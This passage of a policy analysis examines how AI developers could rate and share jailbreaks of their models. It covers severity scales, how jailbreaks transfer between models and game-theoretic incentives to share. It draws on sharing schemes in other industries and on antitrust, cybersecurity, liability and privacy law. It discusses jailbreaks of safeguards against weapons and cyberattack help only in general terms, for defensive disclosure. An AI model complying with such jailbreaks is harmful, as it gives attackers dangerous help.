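A bigger problem is that 0din's formula measures how detailed and accurate an answer is, but not how much harm it could do. The standard tests include instructions for making a nerve agent and the text of the opening chapter of *Harry Potter*, and the formula gives both the same weight. It also ignores whether the answer is available elsewhere. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes the score as a way to standardise how vulnerabilities are triaged and disclosed. The score can help 0din sort submissions, but a government would learn little from it about how dangerous a jailbreak is.

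### How the other scales miss transfer

Transfer could lower a jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's and the FMF's scales, because both compare the jailbroken model with what attackers can already use, including other AI models. Suppose company A's and company B's models both refuse to help with an attack, but the same prompt gets either model to help. A's graders could decide that attackers gain nothing from A's model because they can already jailbreak B's, and B's graders could decide the same about A's. Both companies would then rate the jailbreak as informational, even though together they could cut off the help. The scales could prevent this by counting only the help that other models give without a jailbreak.

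A rating is also specific to the model on which the technique was tested. If A's model is bad at hacking, a jailbreak that removes all its restraints may give an attacker nothing new, so A's graders would score the gain as zero and stop there. On B's more capable model, the same technique might unlock attacks that no public tool can carry out. In the replays by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks on weakly defended models rarely worked against the best-defended ones, so B may often be safe. But a model can be bad at hacking and still have strong defences, and A can't tell from its own rating how B's model would respond.

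Differences in safeguards can have the opposite effect. The other models in Anthropic's comparison did what Fable 5 had refused to do, and Anthropic says they found the flaws without a bypass. Their developers had nothing to patch unless they wanted their models to start refusing the same requests. A report of Amazon's method would have shown them more about which requests Anthropic blocks than about a weakness in their own products.

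### Whom to tell, and how fast

Anthropic has said that its response to a jailbreak will depend on the rating. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to cripple a power grid, it will start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. When it identifies a significant jailbreak, it will notify the relevant government officials and give them its new safeguards to test.

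Those commitments don't include telling other developers about jailbreaks. Anthropic can do so through the FMF's information-sharing agreement, and a common scale could give members a threshold for sending warnings. But a threshold based on severity alone could lead members to warn each other about the wrong jailbreaks.

Suppose each level on Anthropic's scale is five times as serious as the one below, and a CJS-1 jailbreak counts as 1 unit of harm. A CJS-2 jailbreak then counts as 5 and a CJS-3 as 25. The CJS-2 jailbreak has a 60 percent chance of working on each of four competitors' models, while the CJS-3 has only a 5 percent chance. If each would be as harmful on those models as on the original, the expected harm at the four competitors is

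$$4 \times 0.6 \times 5 = 12 \quad \text{and} \quad 4 \times 0.05 \times 25 = 5$$

The developer should fix the CJS-3 jailbreak on its own model first, but its competitors have more reason to hear about the CJS-2 one.

A developer could therefore record how severe each jailbreak is and how likely it is to work on other models. It rarely knows that likelihood precisely, but it can make a reasonable guess from whether the technique got past a classifier, how reliably it works and whether it depends on a quirk of one model. The table shows one way to combine the two judgements.

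| Severity | Likely to work elsewhere | Unlikely to work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| High | Tell the government and every developer that may be affected the same day, and give the full prompt only to named engineers | Tell the government and fix the model, then send other developers a short warning |
| Low | Send other developers a description in the next regular batch | Fix it if the cost is reasonable |

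A developer shouldn't wait for a final rating before warning anyone about a jailbreak that looks severe. Comparing the jailbreak with other tools takes time, and Anthropic, the government and Amazon spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence on Fable 5. If the jailbreak turns out to be minor, the competitors it warned will have lost only a few hours of testing.

The score for how easily attackers can obtain a jailbreak can mislead a developer who is deciding whether to warn competitors privately. A jailbreak already on public forums gets full marks, though competitors can find it there without help. If a jailbreak took an expert months to discover, it gets zero, even when a warning is the only way competitors would learn about it. For private warnings, a developer should look at the other three scores before the total. If the secret jailbreak then leaks, the developer should raise its rating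 and tell everyone who received the first warning that they have less time to finish their fixes.

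## Do competing developers have reason to share?

Every developer would like to hear about the jailbreaks its competitors observe, but sharing the ones it observes itself mostly helps others. Sharing can still be worthwhile if each company expects the others to stop when it stops. This works best among companies that have similar defences and can tell who is contributing. Sharing schemes in other industries have struggled to keep a broad group of members contributing.

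### What a developer risks and gains

When company A sends company B a jailbreak that worked on A's model, A reveals a weakness in its own product. The Frontier Model Forum's permitted uses of shared information don't include advertising, but a salesperson at B who knows about the failure could still hint to a customer that A's model is unsafe.

B could also take the finding to the government, as Amazon did with a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon had found that jailbreak itself, but after its report, a company's lawyers may hesitate to give competitors similar material.

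Sharing also takes staff time. Somebody at A has to write up the jailbreak, remove the harmful answers, get approval and answer B's questions. The people who can do this are often the ones A needs to patch its own model.

If customers choose a developer because its model resists misuse, that developer loses some of its advantage when it shares jailbreaks that help a competitor catch up. This matters most to the developers with the strongest safeguards, and the jailbreaks that work on their models are also the most likely to work on others.

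B saves the cost of finding the jailbreak itself, but it probably benefits more from learning about the jailbreak before an attacker uses it.

A also has a reason to protect B even if B never sends anything back. If a jailbroken model helped someone shut down a hospital network, lawmakers might impose new rules on every developer. But A might not suffer for B's failure. The export controls of June 2026 applied only to Anthropic's models, and its competitors could keep selling theirs.

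### An invented example with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each discover one jailbreak a month. Sending it to the other company takes staff time and causes embarrassment, which together count as a loss of 1 unit. Receiving one is worth 10 units if it works on the recipient's model, which happens 40 percent of the time, so it is worth $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ units on average. The table shows each company's monthly gain.

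| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1, B gets 4 |
| A stays silent | A gets 4, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

If B shares, A gets 4 by staying silent and 3 by sharing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and loses 1 by sharing. A therefore does better by staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 0 although they could have had 3 each by sharing.

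The companies can escape it if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each shares every month until the other fails to, and then never shares again. Let $\delta$ be the weight that a company gives to next month's gains compared with this month's. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a gain of 10 next month is worth 9 today. Sharing forever is then worth

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

A company that stops sharing gets 4 this month and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if

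$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 4, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \geq 0.25$$

Almost any company that expects to be in business next month would give that month a weight of at least 25 percent. But the example assumes that each company immediately notices when the other stops sharing and that both benefit equally.

A can't see which jailbreaks B has found, so if B sends nothing for a month, A can't tell whether B is withholding jailbreaks or found none. Suppose A needs four months to conclude that B is withholding. B can then collect a payoff of 4 a month for four months before A stops sharing, so sharing lasts only if $\delta^4 \geq 0.25$, or $\delta \geq 0.71$. A patient company would still meet this condition, but B could delay detection much longer by sending old prompts from public forums.

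Suppose A's model is much better defended, so A's jailbreaks work on B's model 60 percent of the time and B's work on A's only 5 percent of the time. When both share, B gains $6 - 1 = 5$ a month, while A gets $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. A would rather neither shared, however much it cares about the future. The replays by Dziemian and colleagues suggest that differences this large are realistic, although they used prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. B could solve the problem by giving A something else of value. If B gave A something worth 2 units a month, for example, A would gain 1.5 and B would still gain 3.

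**Shared consequences.** Suppose the transfer rate is 40 percent again, but A loses 3 whenever a jailbreak it kept quiet about works on B's model, because the scandal hurts both companies. Sending a warning then spares A an average loss of $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, which is more than the 1 it loses by sending it, so A should warn B even if B never sends a warning back. The more strongly developers believe that one company's disaster would hurt them all, the less they need to worry about getting something in return.

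### Why firms might keep quiet even when sharing is free

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that firms can have a reason to stay silent even if sharing costs nothing. They modelled two firms that each protect some information, such as customer records. Firm $i$ spends $x_i$ on security and would lose $L_i$ in a breach. The other firm, $j$, shares a fraction $\theta_j$ of what its own spending produces. Firm $i$'s probability of a breach, $P_i$, depends on its own spending and on what it receives. It chooses $x_i$ to minimise its total expected cost:

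$$P_i(x_i,\ \theta_j x_j)\,L_i + x_i$$

In the simplest version of the model, help from the other firm is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 8 without sharing. If each shares half of what it learns, each spends about 5.33 and gets another 2.67 worth of protection from the other. Both are as safe as before, at two thirds of the cost. In other versions, sharing can make a firm safer or less safe, but it always lowers the firm's total expected cost.

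Yet Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share if it can choose. When firm 1 shares more, firm 2 cuts its own spending and has less to share in return, so sharing leaves firm 1 worse off.

One proposal is for a sharing organisation to charge each member for the other members' actual losses, and to pay each member a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the others could expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Each member would then care about the others' breaches as much as its own.

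Several of their assumptions fit AI developers badly, including that one firm's breach doesn't affect the other's profits. They acknowledge that a firm that profited from its competitor's breach would have another reason to stay silent. A jailbreak scandal at one developer could send customers to its competitor or bring regulation on both.

They also count only the firms' own losses. The victim of a jailbreak is often someone else, such as a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into. Charging A for B's losses would therefore leave out most of the harm, unless B had to compensate the victims.

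The argument against sharing also depends on firm 2 spending less once it gets help. A developer might employ fewer testers if its competitors sent it their jailbreaks. But a jailbreak report is useful only to a company that can test it and retrain a classifier, so receiving reports could make spending on that work more worthwhile. Gordon and colleagues mention a case in which shared information increases the value of a firm's own spending, but call it unrealistic. If it applies to jailbreaks, their equations imply that firm 2 would spend more after hearing from firm 1, and that firm 1 would benefit as long as firm 2 shared some of what it learned.

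### When customers reward sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by including customers. In their model, two competing firms decide how much to invest in security ($t$) and what share of their security information to reveal to each other ($s$, from 0 to 1). Then they set prices. These decisions change the demand for firm $i$'s product by

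$$B_i = t_i - \alpha t_j + d\,t_j s_j - g(s_i, s_j)$$

Customers like firm $i$'s investment, but some leave if firm $j$ invests more, and $\alpha$ measures how many. The term with $d$ is the extra confidence customers have in firm $i$ because firm $j$ shares what it has learned. The last term, $g$, is what firm $i$ loses if news of its own breaches leaks.

If $d$ is large enough compared with the risk of leaks, both firms share some information, though never all of it. Sharing makes the competitor's product more attractive, so the competitor raises its price, and the firm that shared can then charge more too. Firms whose products are close substitutes gain most from this, because they would otherwise have to cut prices aggressively. Larger firms also share more, because they earn the benefit on more sales. If $d$ is negative, neither firm shares anything.

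AI developers sell similar products and some are very large, which should favor sharing under the model, but $d$ can be positive only if customers know about the sharing and value it. Developers exchange jailbreaks confidentially, and many users notice safeguards mainly when a chatbot refuses a harmless request. A bank choosing a chatbot for its customers might care more, especially if the developers published evidence that sharing had helped.

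Gal-Or and Ghose also considered security costs that rise with sales. Sharing can then lower a competitor's cost per sale, which lets the competitor cut prices, so firms have less reason to share. This version may fit AI better, because a classifier that checks every request costs more to run as usage grows. A tip from A that let B use a cheaper classifier could help B undercut A.

In January 2003, a security company called NGSS accused the CERT Coordination Center of passing information about a vulnerability to NGSS's potential competitors, and stopped working with the center. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks could lose a major developer in the same way if the developer no longer trusted it to prevent leaks.

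In the model, firms that decide for themselves share less than would maximise their combined profits. Even the profit-maximising amount is less than is best for society, because profits don't include all of the benefit to customers. With jailbreaks, the gap is probably larger, since many of the people at risk aren't customers of any AI company.

### Sharing centres in finance and other industries

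The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI. The government began encouraging critical industries to create ISACs in 1998, and financial companies were among those that did. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it told an ISAC.

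The survey covered companies in general, many of which may not have belonged to an ISAC, so it doesn't show how much banks shared with each other. It also dates from the ISACs' early years. Gordon and colleagues blamed the lack of any reward for reporting and companies' fears of damaging their reputations and helping competitors.

AI developers have less reason than banks to warn each other. A bank can lose its own money when a thief reuses a method that worked on another bank, while a developer may lose nothing when somebody uses its model to commit a crime. If developers had to pay for the harm, their motive would be closer to that of banks.

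### How one member's departure emptied a database

The Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS) gives much better data on participation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, set it up in 2016 to pass technical signs of cyberattacks, called indicators, between government agencies, companies and foreign partners. Joining is free and voluntary. The table uses figures from a 2025 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG), *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

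| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants understates the programme's reach, because some of them are ISACs, which CyberScoop notes may include hundreds of organisations. But contributions did fall, mostly because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. The cybersecurity news site The Record reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns, and that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

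The recovery in 2024 was just as fragile. One cybersecurity company joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators available to all participants and 83 percent of those available to federal agencies. Without it, the total across both collections would have been roughly 1.5 million. The reported total probably counts many indicators twice, because the company added more than 4 million to each collection.

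Much of the material was hard to use. Defense One (2022) reports an earlier finding by the inspector general that most indicators lacked the context people needed to act on them. In the 2025 audit, CISA officials said participants had more trouble picking out what was relevant to their industry than handling the volume. Some federal agencies didn't want to spend staff time preparing material for others, or thought they had nothing unique to offer.

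The inspector general's auditors asked 135 participants for feedback on the programme, and only 10 gave it. Those 10 called the programme useful, but they were probably among the most engaged.

An exchange of jailbreaks could easily come to depend on one contributor too. If one or two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members supply most of the useful material, the exchange could collapse when one of them leaves or loses interest.

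Context matters even more for jailbreaks than for indicators. A company can automatically block a malicious web address without knowing much about it, but it has to test a jailbreak on its own model and build a defence. Experience with AIS therefore supports the Frontier Model Forum's decision to keep its exchange narrow.

CISA also hides contributors' identities, which reduces embarrassment. Anonymity would work less well among six AI developers, who could often guess whose model had been jailbroken.

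### Sharing signs of terrorism and child abuse

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a shared database of hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets a company recognise a known image or video without receiving the file itself. Members can use the database to help each other find terrorist material, and each decides what to do about a match.

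Hashes remove some of the reasons not to share. They are easy to produce and of little use to a thief, and a match on one company's service doesn't show that another company's technology failed. Jailbreaks have no equally good substitute. A hash of a prompt would match only an exact copy, so an attacker could defeat it by changing a few words. Developers could still compare hashes before exchanging the full text of prompts, to check whether they had already seen the same ones.

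The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, runs a scheme called Lantern. It launched in August 2023 after a two-year pilot. Companies use it to share signals such as web addresses, hashes and account details, so that one company can recognise an offender or a file that another has already found.

Ten companies were taking part in Lantern when BSR, a consultancy, assessed the program's effects on human rights. By the end of 2025, 31 companies had enrolled, and they had shared more than 2 million signals since the program began, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

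Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025. About 96 percent were web addresses or hashes, 6,941 were pieces of account information, and 32,729 were keywords or prompts for generative AI. Competing companies therefore already exchange some prompts, though these are meant to expose people seeking child abuse material and aren't necessarily jailbreaks.

Members probably stay involved for several reasons. No respectable company wants to be known for tolerating child abuse, and offenders often use more than one service, so another company's signal can reveal something a member's own staff missed. Members can also see results. The Tech Coalition counted enforcement actions against 102,082 accounts in 2024 and 31,504 in 2025, excluding action taken by the companies that sent the signals. According to its *2025 Year in review*, three financial institutions joined that year after a pilot showed that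 exchanging signals about financially motivated exploitation was useful.

Lantern also screens its members. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025), a company applies, goes through a compliance review, and then signs a legal agreement with the other participants. Members are expected to review signals by hand and confirm a violation of their own rules before acting.

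BSR warned that companies without enough reviewers might send or act on unchecked signals. It also worried that smaller companies might rely on Lantern and neglect their own moderation, much as the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model cut their own spending.

Sharing a jailbreak is more embarrassing than sharing most Lantern signals, because it shows that the sender's own safeguards failed, whereas a signal about an offender mainly reflects on that person. AI developers may therefore find it easier to start by sharing the accounts of people who repeatedly attack their models, and add the prompts once they trust each other. Two companies could also run a trial in which each reports how many of the other's jailbreaks worked on its own models, which could show managers whether the exchange is worth the staff time.

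Even Lantern has members that contribute little. The Tech Coalition's report for 2025 names eight companies that weren't yet contributing regularly, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom. The Frontier Model Forum could also name its inactive members without revealing any jailbreaks. This would make it easier to see who isn't sharing, but members would need to judge each company's contributions by how many of its jailbreaks worked on another developer's model. Otherwise a company could avoid being named by sending prompts that everyone already has.

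## What does the law allow developers to share?

US and EU competition law almost certainly allow developers to send each other jailbreaks and fixes. Lawyers have more reason to worry about other information sent with them, such as a user's identity or a remark about a delayed launch, and about the written record a warning creates. The US law that gives the clearest protection was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and it may not cover jailbreaks that produce weapons instructions.

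### When an exchange between competitors is unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court named the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as the most important factors. The first factor counts against AI developers, because a few large companies make most of the leading models. The second favors them, because a jailbreak prompt shows company B how company A's model fails, but not what A will charge or when it will launch its next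 model. A plaintiff could argue that companies compete less on safety if they share every discovery, but would have to show that this harmed competition overall.

If competitors can't lawfully exchange certain information directly, sending it through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) doesn't make the exchange lawful. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes how a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against casino hotels in Atlantic City. The hotels had allegedly fed current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures into the same pricing software, knowing that their competitors did too.

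A good motive doesn't exempt developers from antitrust law. In 1978, an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and lost. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case to warn against letting agencies accept harm to competition in return for safety benefits. Developers who share jailbreaks should therefore base any legal defense on the technical content of what they send, which does little to restrict competition.

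The table gives rough judgements of the antitrust risk in different things that A might tell B.

| What A tells B | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt or a description of the technique | Very low | It is technical information about a flaw |
| A classifier that blocks the attack | Very low | B still decides whether to use it |
| What the classifier costs A per request | Higher | Knowing a competitor's costs makes it easier to coordinate prices |
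| "We've postponed our launch to fix this" | Higher | It reveals A's plans |
| "Let's both hold our launches until we've fixed this" | High | It proposes an agreement to limit output |
| "Let's both ban this customer" | High | A joint refusal to serve someone can be an illegal boycott |

Engineers can avoid most of the risk by leaving business information out of their messages, and each company can decide for itself how to respond.

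### Official guidance on sharing

The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, addressed a similar question in April 2014. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, they said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were referring to technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs, output or strategic plans.

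The 2014 statement predates today's chatbots, but a jailbreak prompt is much like a threat signature. Mondaq likewise compares sharing model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to sharing cybersecurity information, and places discussions of release dates and training investment closer to the legal limit.

In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their broader 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The FTC approved the withdrawal by three votes to two. The agencies considered the guidelines unreliable and told companies to consult the statutes and past cases instead. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the agencies had already withdrawn health care statements that protected certain kinds of information sharing.

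The withdrawal left the law unchanged and the 2014 statement in place, but it removed the general method of analysis that the statement had built on. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, the guidelines covered information exchanges and included "safety zones". The main one probably wouldn't have helped the FMF, since it was for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of a market.

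Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, now chairs the FTC. In early 2026, he and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidance should contain, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. The comment period ended in late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026). Companies were still waiting for replacement guidance in June. In September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance that could cover AI safety. Neither agency appears to have issued any by early December.

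Developers could also describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department would state whether it currently intended to challenge the exchange. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the department's antitrust division, said in September that anybody at a leading AI developer who wanted to raise a concern "would get a meeting".

A letter or policy statement describes only what the agencies intend to do. Courts may find it persuasive, but customers and state governments can still sue. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, which helps explain why a company's lawyers might hesitate over an exchange that is probably lawful.

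### The waiver that Anthropic wanted

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down together and on the US government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that a few days later FTC chair Ferguson gave his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

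Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. Most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but saw some value in guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety.

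This dispute is mainly about agreements to delay new models, which restrict what companies offer customers. Exchanging jailbreaks doesn't need the same waiver, but the dispute gives lawyers reason to worry about any contact between safety teams. On 18 September, subscribers filed a proposed class action that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. According to The Legal 500, the complaint cites Amodei's public call and other executives' endorsements. If the case gets to the point where the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, they could also ask for messages about jailbreaks.

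An older statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, could reduce this risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes it as partial protection. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture under the Act pay only actual damages, rather than triple, if they lose an antitrust case. The Act's definition of a joint venture includes exchanging research information, so a shared project on jailbreak defences might qualify.

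### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated behaviour that have the object or effect of restricting competition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking this rule.

In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission focuses on commercially sensitive information, such as prices, costs, capacity and future plans. Companies that share this information can predict each other's behaviour and may stop competing as hard. Even a single disclosure can break competition law. If one developer emails another its launch date, the recipient can be held liable for receiving it unless it clearly objects or reports the disclosure.

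A jailbreak and its fix tell B little about A's commercial behaviour, so they should rarely raise a problem under Article 101. If an exchange did restrict competition, the companies could still defend it by meeting four conditions:

- It improves products or promotes technical progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restriction is indispensable.
- It doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

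Companies normally have to make this assessment themselves. As in the US, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and they don't deal specifically with jailbreaks.

### Is the 2015 information-sharing law still in force?

The antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which companies may share with each other and with the government for cybersecurity purposes. If they follow the Act's rules, the exchange doesn't violate federal antitrust law, and nobody can sue them for sharing or receiving the information. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* also lists protections relating to disclosure, legal privilege and regulatory use, which mainly apply to information that companies give the government.

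Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has renewed it only for short periods since.

| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another temporary extension |

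The February renewal also applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This protected companies that had shared information during the lapses, but they couldn't have counted on that protection at the time.

The Act was in force in early December 2026 but due to expire within days. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House had passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that negotiators were discussing a temporary budget that would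 run into late March. Congress attached the Act to the previous temporary budget and could do so again.

If the Act lapses, its protections still cover anything companies shared under it beforehand. New exchanges wouldn't become illegal, but companies would have to rely on ordinary antitrust, privacy and liability law. A lapse could do more harm to Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) wrote that the program would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act.

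### Does a jailbreak count as a cyber threat indicator?

The Act's definitions fit some jailbreaks much better than others. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability or "a method of defeating a security control". Security controls are measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. A cybersecurity threat is an action that may result in an unauthorised attempt to harm any of these three properties, but the term excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

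Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on company A's model that can look up customers' accounts, and a jailbreak makes it reveal another customer's balance. Company A could almost certainly share the prompt under the Act, because the leak breaches the confidentiality of information in the bank's system and the prompt describes how to defeat the control meant to prevent it.

**A jailbreak that obtains weapons instructions.** Suppose a subscriber gets A's model to explain how to make a nerve agent. No private data leaks, and the system keeps running. The safeguard that failed was meant to protect the public from what the model can do, but the Act's definition concerns controls that protect a computer system and its data. The subscriber may also have violated only A's consumer terms of service. The prompt may therefore fall outside the Act, even though the possible harm is far greater than from a leaked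 bank balance.

A's lawyers could still argue that the jailbreak falls within the law's definitions, because a classifier is a technical control and tricking it interferes with the integrity of the system. They would have a stronger case if the same jailbreak could also make the bank's chatbot leak data, because the prompt would then describe a security vulnerability regardless of how the first attacker had used it. Congress wrote the definitions years before the first popular chatbots, and they don't settle whether the jailbreak is covered.

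Cyber jailbreaks fall in between. If a prompt gets A's model to help someone break into a hospital's network, the hospital's system is under threat even if A's isn't. The Act covers other attributes of a cybersecurity threat, so A could plausibly share details of that attack. The FMF's agreement covers cyber and weapons jailbreaks, but its members may have less protection when they share weapons jailbreaks.

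The same gap affects fixes. A classifier that stops data leaks is a defensive measure under the Act, but one that only blocks questions about nerve agents may not be. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but that alone wouldn't make the Act cover weapons jailbreaks. Congress could cover them by extending the Act's definitions to include methods of getting past safeguards against serious misuse of an AI model.

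Sharing a jailbreak that the Act doesn't cover isn't automatically illegal. The companies lose the Act's guaranteed defence against antitrust claims, but ordinary antitrust law probably allows the exchange anyway.

### How a record can help a plaintiff

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may lead developers to ignore jailbreak reports. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence.

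A formula from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, shows how. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

$$C < P \times L$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a new classifier would cost a developer $200,000, and a successful attack would cause $50 million of damage. If the developer has no reason to put the chance of such an attack above 0.1 percent, the expected loss is at most $50,000, and going without the classifier looks reasonable. Then a competitor warns the developer that criminals are using a jailbreak that works on its model. If the chance is now 2 percent, the expected loss is $1 million, and going without the classifier looks careless.

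Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but knowledge of a danger matters in ordinary negligence cases too. A warning can therefore create a record at A that it knew about its own flaw, and a record at B of when it learned that it might have the same one.

A developer that ignores a warning can still be liable, because courts also ask what a reasonable company should have known. A jury may not sympathise with a developer that didn't read the safety reports it received. A record showing that the developer fixed the problem quickly can help its defence. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use improvements made after an injury to prove negligence. The legal risk is greatest for a company that learns of a serious jailbreak and does nothing, or one that has released an open-weight model and can't patch the copies.

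The law is much less clear about when a developer has to pay for a crime committed with its model's help. The criminal's decision may break the legal link between the model's flaw and the harm, depending on how predictable the crime was. Developers take the possibility seriously. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, but backed away from it after public criticism. Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start.

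The 2015 Act would help only a little. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing or receiving an indicator, and it doesn't create a duty to act on one. But it doesn't protect A or B from a lawsuit over harm their models helped cause.

### Users' conversations

A jailbreak observed in real use comes from somebody's conversation, which may contain names, medical details or a company's secrets. Before a company shares an indicator, the 2015 Act requires it to remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

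When the Act doesn't apply, other privacy rules still do. The US Stored Communications Act limits when some online services may disclose the contents of users' messages. It has exceptions, including when users consent and when the disclosure is to protect the provider's rights or property. Congress passed it in 1986, and it isn't clear how it applies to conversations with an AI. Developers also have to keep the promises in their privacy policies and in their contracts with business customers.

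In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for sharing personal data. A developer could rely on its legitimate interest in preventing misuse, unless the user's interests outweigh it. The developer would have to share no more data than necessary and tell users what kinds of recipients might get their data. Material about suspected crimes can be subject to stricter rules.

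These rules mostly allow developers to share the technique. A's staff can copy the wording that got past the safeguards, replace the personal details and send B a prompt that identifies nobody. Labelled conversations need more work, because a thousand of them may contain personal details that an automatic filter misses. Account details are the hardest to share, because their purpose is to help B recognise a person. A could share them only for users it has strong evidence against, and B should check that evidence before banning anyone.

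### When a developer has to tell a government

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

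| Rules | Who receives the report | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California also requires developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

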